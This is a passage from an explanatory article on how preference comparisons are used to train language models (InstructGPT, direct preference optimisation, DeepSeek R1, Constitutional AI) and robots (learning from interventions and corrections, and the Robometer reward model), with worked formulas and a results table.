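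Stable scores can still be useless, however. In *Order Matters*, Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models sequences of pictures, such as the steps of a recipe, with some steps swapped. Two relatively small models picked the correct sequence from a pair only about half the time, and they favoured the first option by up to 15%. Scoring the sequences one at a time did not help, because the models gave similarly high scores to correct and shuffled versions. Judging a robot's trajectory also requires understanding the order of events, which may be one reason RL-VLM-F and VLM-AR3L compare single images.

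### Two replies to one prompt

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the finished reply is a trajectory. Someone who picks the better of two replies to the same prompt is therefore comparing two complete trajectories from the same starting state.

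Comparing two complete replies to the same prompt avoids several difficulties that arise with robot clips. Neither reply starts from a better position, and the reader sees how both end. Once a token is chosen, the resulting text is certain, so partial return and regret predict the same preference. The reader can also reread the first reply after finishing the second. The credit assignment problem remains, because a single verdict covers hundreds of tokens.

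After training models to summarise text this way, OpenAI applied the same method to general instructions in InstructGPT (2022). Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labellers then ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, up to 36 for a ranking of nine, and fitted a reward model to them with the Bradley-Terry loss. Finally, they trained the language model on that reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they had started with. Labellers preferred the replies of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

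OpenAI's labellers ranked the replies and also graded each one from one to seven. OpenAI chose to train the reward model on the rankings, even though any two labellers agreed on only about 73% of the comparisons.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. It starts from a known result about training with a penalty of strength β. If π₀ is the original model and r is the reward, the best new model π satisfies

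r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

for every prompt x and reply y. The reward of a reply therefore depends on how much more likely the new model is to write it than the old one was. The last term, Z(x), would require a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute. But it is the same for all replies to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two of them:

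P(A over B) = logistic( β log( π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ) − β log( π(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ) )

At the start of training, π equals π₀ and the predicted probability is one half. If β is 0.1 and training has raised the log probability of reply A by 5 and lowered that of reply B by 5, the difference is 10 and the predicted probability of preferring A is logistic(0.1 × 10), or 73.1%. The program adjusts π until such predictions match the labellers' choices. Contrastive preference learning later used a similar substitution for robots.

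Here comparisons have a mathematical advantage that doesn't come only from having a reward model. They cancel Z(x), which would stay in the formula if people rated a single reply. A 2024 method called KTO can still learn from replies that people marked as good or bad, but it has to estimate a reference point to replace Z(x).

### Answers that a program can check

Developers don't need comparisons when a program can verify a reply, for example by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem or running tests on code. The model is then rewarded for being correct. This reward is a rating with two grades, and it requires no human judgement.

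According to its 2025 account of the R1 model, DeepSeek used comparisons only for helpfulness, which has neither a right answer nor a clear threshold. A language model chose the better reply in each of about 66,000 pairs, and DeepSeek fitted a reward model to those choices. For safety, it fitted a second reward model to single labels, using about 106,000 prompts with replies marked as safe or unsafe. For mathematics and coding problems, DeepSeek used rules to check the answers.

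Judges can still compare replies when they use written principles or rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good reply. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a language model produces preference labels by using written principles to compare two replies. The judge in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* also compares two replies, using a rubric. Counting rubrics and comparisons as separate shares of training would therefore misclassify both methods.

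These recipes show what each signal is for, but not how much of a leading model's training in 2026 relies on comparisons. We couldn't work this out by counting labels either, because a single automatic test, or a reward model fitted to a few thousand comparisons, can reward millions of attempts.

### A person beside the robot

A person teaching a real robot can catch its arm before it knocks over a glass. To compare trajectories instead, they would have to let the glass fall, then watch two recordings and tell the robot only which one was better.

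HIL-SERL, a 2024 system from the University of California, Berkeley, uses this opportunity. The robot starts with a few demonstrations. A classifier trained on images of success and failure provides the reward, and a person with a hand controller takes over when the robot gets stuck or is about to make a mistake. The robots took one to two and a half hours to learn tasks such as inserting computer parts, and then succeeded nearly 100% of the time. On average they succeeded twice as often as robots trained only by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast.

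Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used a similar mixture for its π\*0.6 model in November 2025. People labelled attempts as successes or failures and took over to correct mistakes. The company used these labels to train a value function to estimate how far the robot was from finishing. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

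Human time alone can't explain why these researchers avoided comparisons. At the pace of White's participants, someone could compare about 1,300 pairs of clips in two and a half hours, enough to teach one of the simulated robots of 2017. But those robots could practise for millions of steps between answers, whereas a real robot practises in real time, wears out, and often needs someone to put the objects back. An intervention reduces the practice a robot needs because it shows the robot what to do in exactly the situation it can't handle.

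Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) point out in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* that intervening places its own burden on the supervisor, who normally has to watch throughout training, guess where the robot is heading and react in time. Their system draws the predicted path on the screen so that the person can see problems before they happen.

### Interventions and corrections turned into pairs

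Cai and colleagues then convert each intervention into preferences. Suppose a simulated car is drifting towards a barrier, and the supervisor steers left when the car's policy would have gone straight. The program records that steering left is better than going straight in the current state. It also predicts the next few states the car would have reached and records the same preference in each. If it predicts four states, one intervention yields preferences for four states the car never entered.

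Training raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the rejected one, with a loss close to that of direct preference optimisation. It also teaches the policy to imitate the supervisor's actual steering. If the method predicts too few steps, the car learns nothing about the dangerous states further on, but if it predicts too many, the copied preference may be wrong, because a left turn that avoids the barrier now could put the car in the oncoming lane two seconds later. In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, the method needed less expert effort than earlier ways of learning from interventions.

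The timing of an intervention also contains information. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot's movements. The program extracts two kinds of pairs from each correction. In the first, it assumes that the corrected path is better than the path the robot had planned. In the second, it assumes that an earlier state is better than a later one, because things were getting worse before the person stepped in. Four successive states give three pairs of the second kind if the program compares only neighbours, and six if it compares them all. A variant allows for a robot that does well at first, by letting the values of the states rise to a peak and then fall until the person intervenes.

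Pairs from the corrected path were particularly good for working out the person's goal, and pairs from before the intervention were good for predicting when people would step in. Combining the two kinds of pairs worked well for both tasks, including for people whose corrections the program hadn't seen in training. An advantage of pairs is that the corrected path doesn't have to be the best possible. People often make a quick fix that is only better than what the robot was about to do.

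However, nobody in this study compared two states. The researchers derived the pairs from a theory of why people intervene, and the theory does not hold if the supervisor looks away for a moment. The pairs are also no clearer than the correction. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of a person who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop with a cup next to it. This moves the arm away from both objects, so the program can't tell which one mattered. In their method, the person can move the laptop instead while the robot repeats the same motion. One of their models could then single out the laptop, although the researchers made all the edits themselves.

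### A million trajectories and no human comparisons

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model for robots partly on comparisons of trajectories. The model, Robometer, takes a video of a robot and an instruction as input and estimates how much of the task is done at each frame. Its training data contain more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people, simulations and many failed attempts.

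Successful demonstrations are easy to label with numbers. If a video has eight frames, the program assigns the first frame a progress of 1/8 and the last a progress of 1. Failed attempts are much harder to label, because a robot may nearly finish, drop the object and start again, and somebody would have to decide how much progress each frame shows. But the program can safely rank a successful attempt at the same task above a failed one. It builds its comparison pairs in three ways, none of which requires a person to compare them.

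- It pairs a success with a failure, or two attempts with different known amounts of progress.
- It pairs videos of two different tasks and prefers the one that matches the instruction.
- It plays part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and prefers the original.

Liang and colleagues tested what the comparisons added. The table shows how well the models ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. It uses Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The new scenes come from three institutions and include robots absent from the training data.

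| Training | Simulated tasks, tau | New real scenes, tau | New real scenes, reward gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress numbers only | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.31 means that about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The second row is the most informative because comparisons helped a great deal even before the model saw any real failures. They did little to improve how well the model tracked progress within a successful video, which was already good.

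Robometer's advantage over a rating-based rival was smaller when both had the same data. The better version of RoboReward, which grades videos from one to five, scored 0.50 on the new scenes, while Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data. Most of Robometer's lead therefore came from its larger dataset, although comparisons allowed it to use the unlabelled failures in that dataset.

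The better rankings carried over to real robots. A robot arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85% after up to 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's reward, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Robometer is trained to avoid this mistake using pairs of mismatched tasks. Neither model has tactile input, so a weak grip affects the reward only once it causes a visible failure.

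### Why the pairs keep coming back

Robometer and the converted interventions support the mathematical explanation more than the human one, because no person had to make these comparisons. Jeon and colleagues had shown in 2020 that one formula could treat many kinds of feedback as choices, and later researchers have found practical reasons to do so. They can often safely assume that one trajectory is better than another, but not by how much. For example, they know that a success beats a failure and that a correction beats the plan it replaced.

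On real robots, though, people mostly took over the controls or marked successes instead of comparing clips, as the human explanation predicts. Robometer trains robots on a reward from its progress estimates, not directly on its comparisons. Those estimates need the numbers from successful demonstrations to set their scale.

Researchers also use comparisons partly because they are convenient. Wang gives the "extensive prior work" on learning from preferences as a reason to turn corrections into pairs, and Wang and colleagues likewise present the existing literature as an advantage of RL-VLM-F. To help separate this convenience from any mathematical advantage, researchers could train Robometer on the same failed attempts with a rough grade for each video instead of pairs, using the fixes that Luu's team made to ratings. If the grades worked as well, the main reason for using pairs would be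 the tools that already exist for them.
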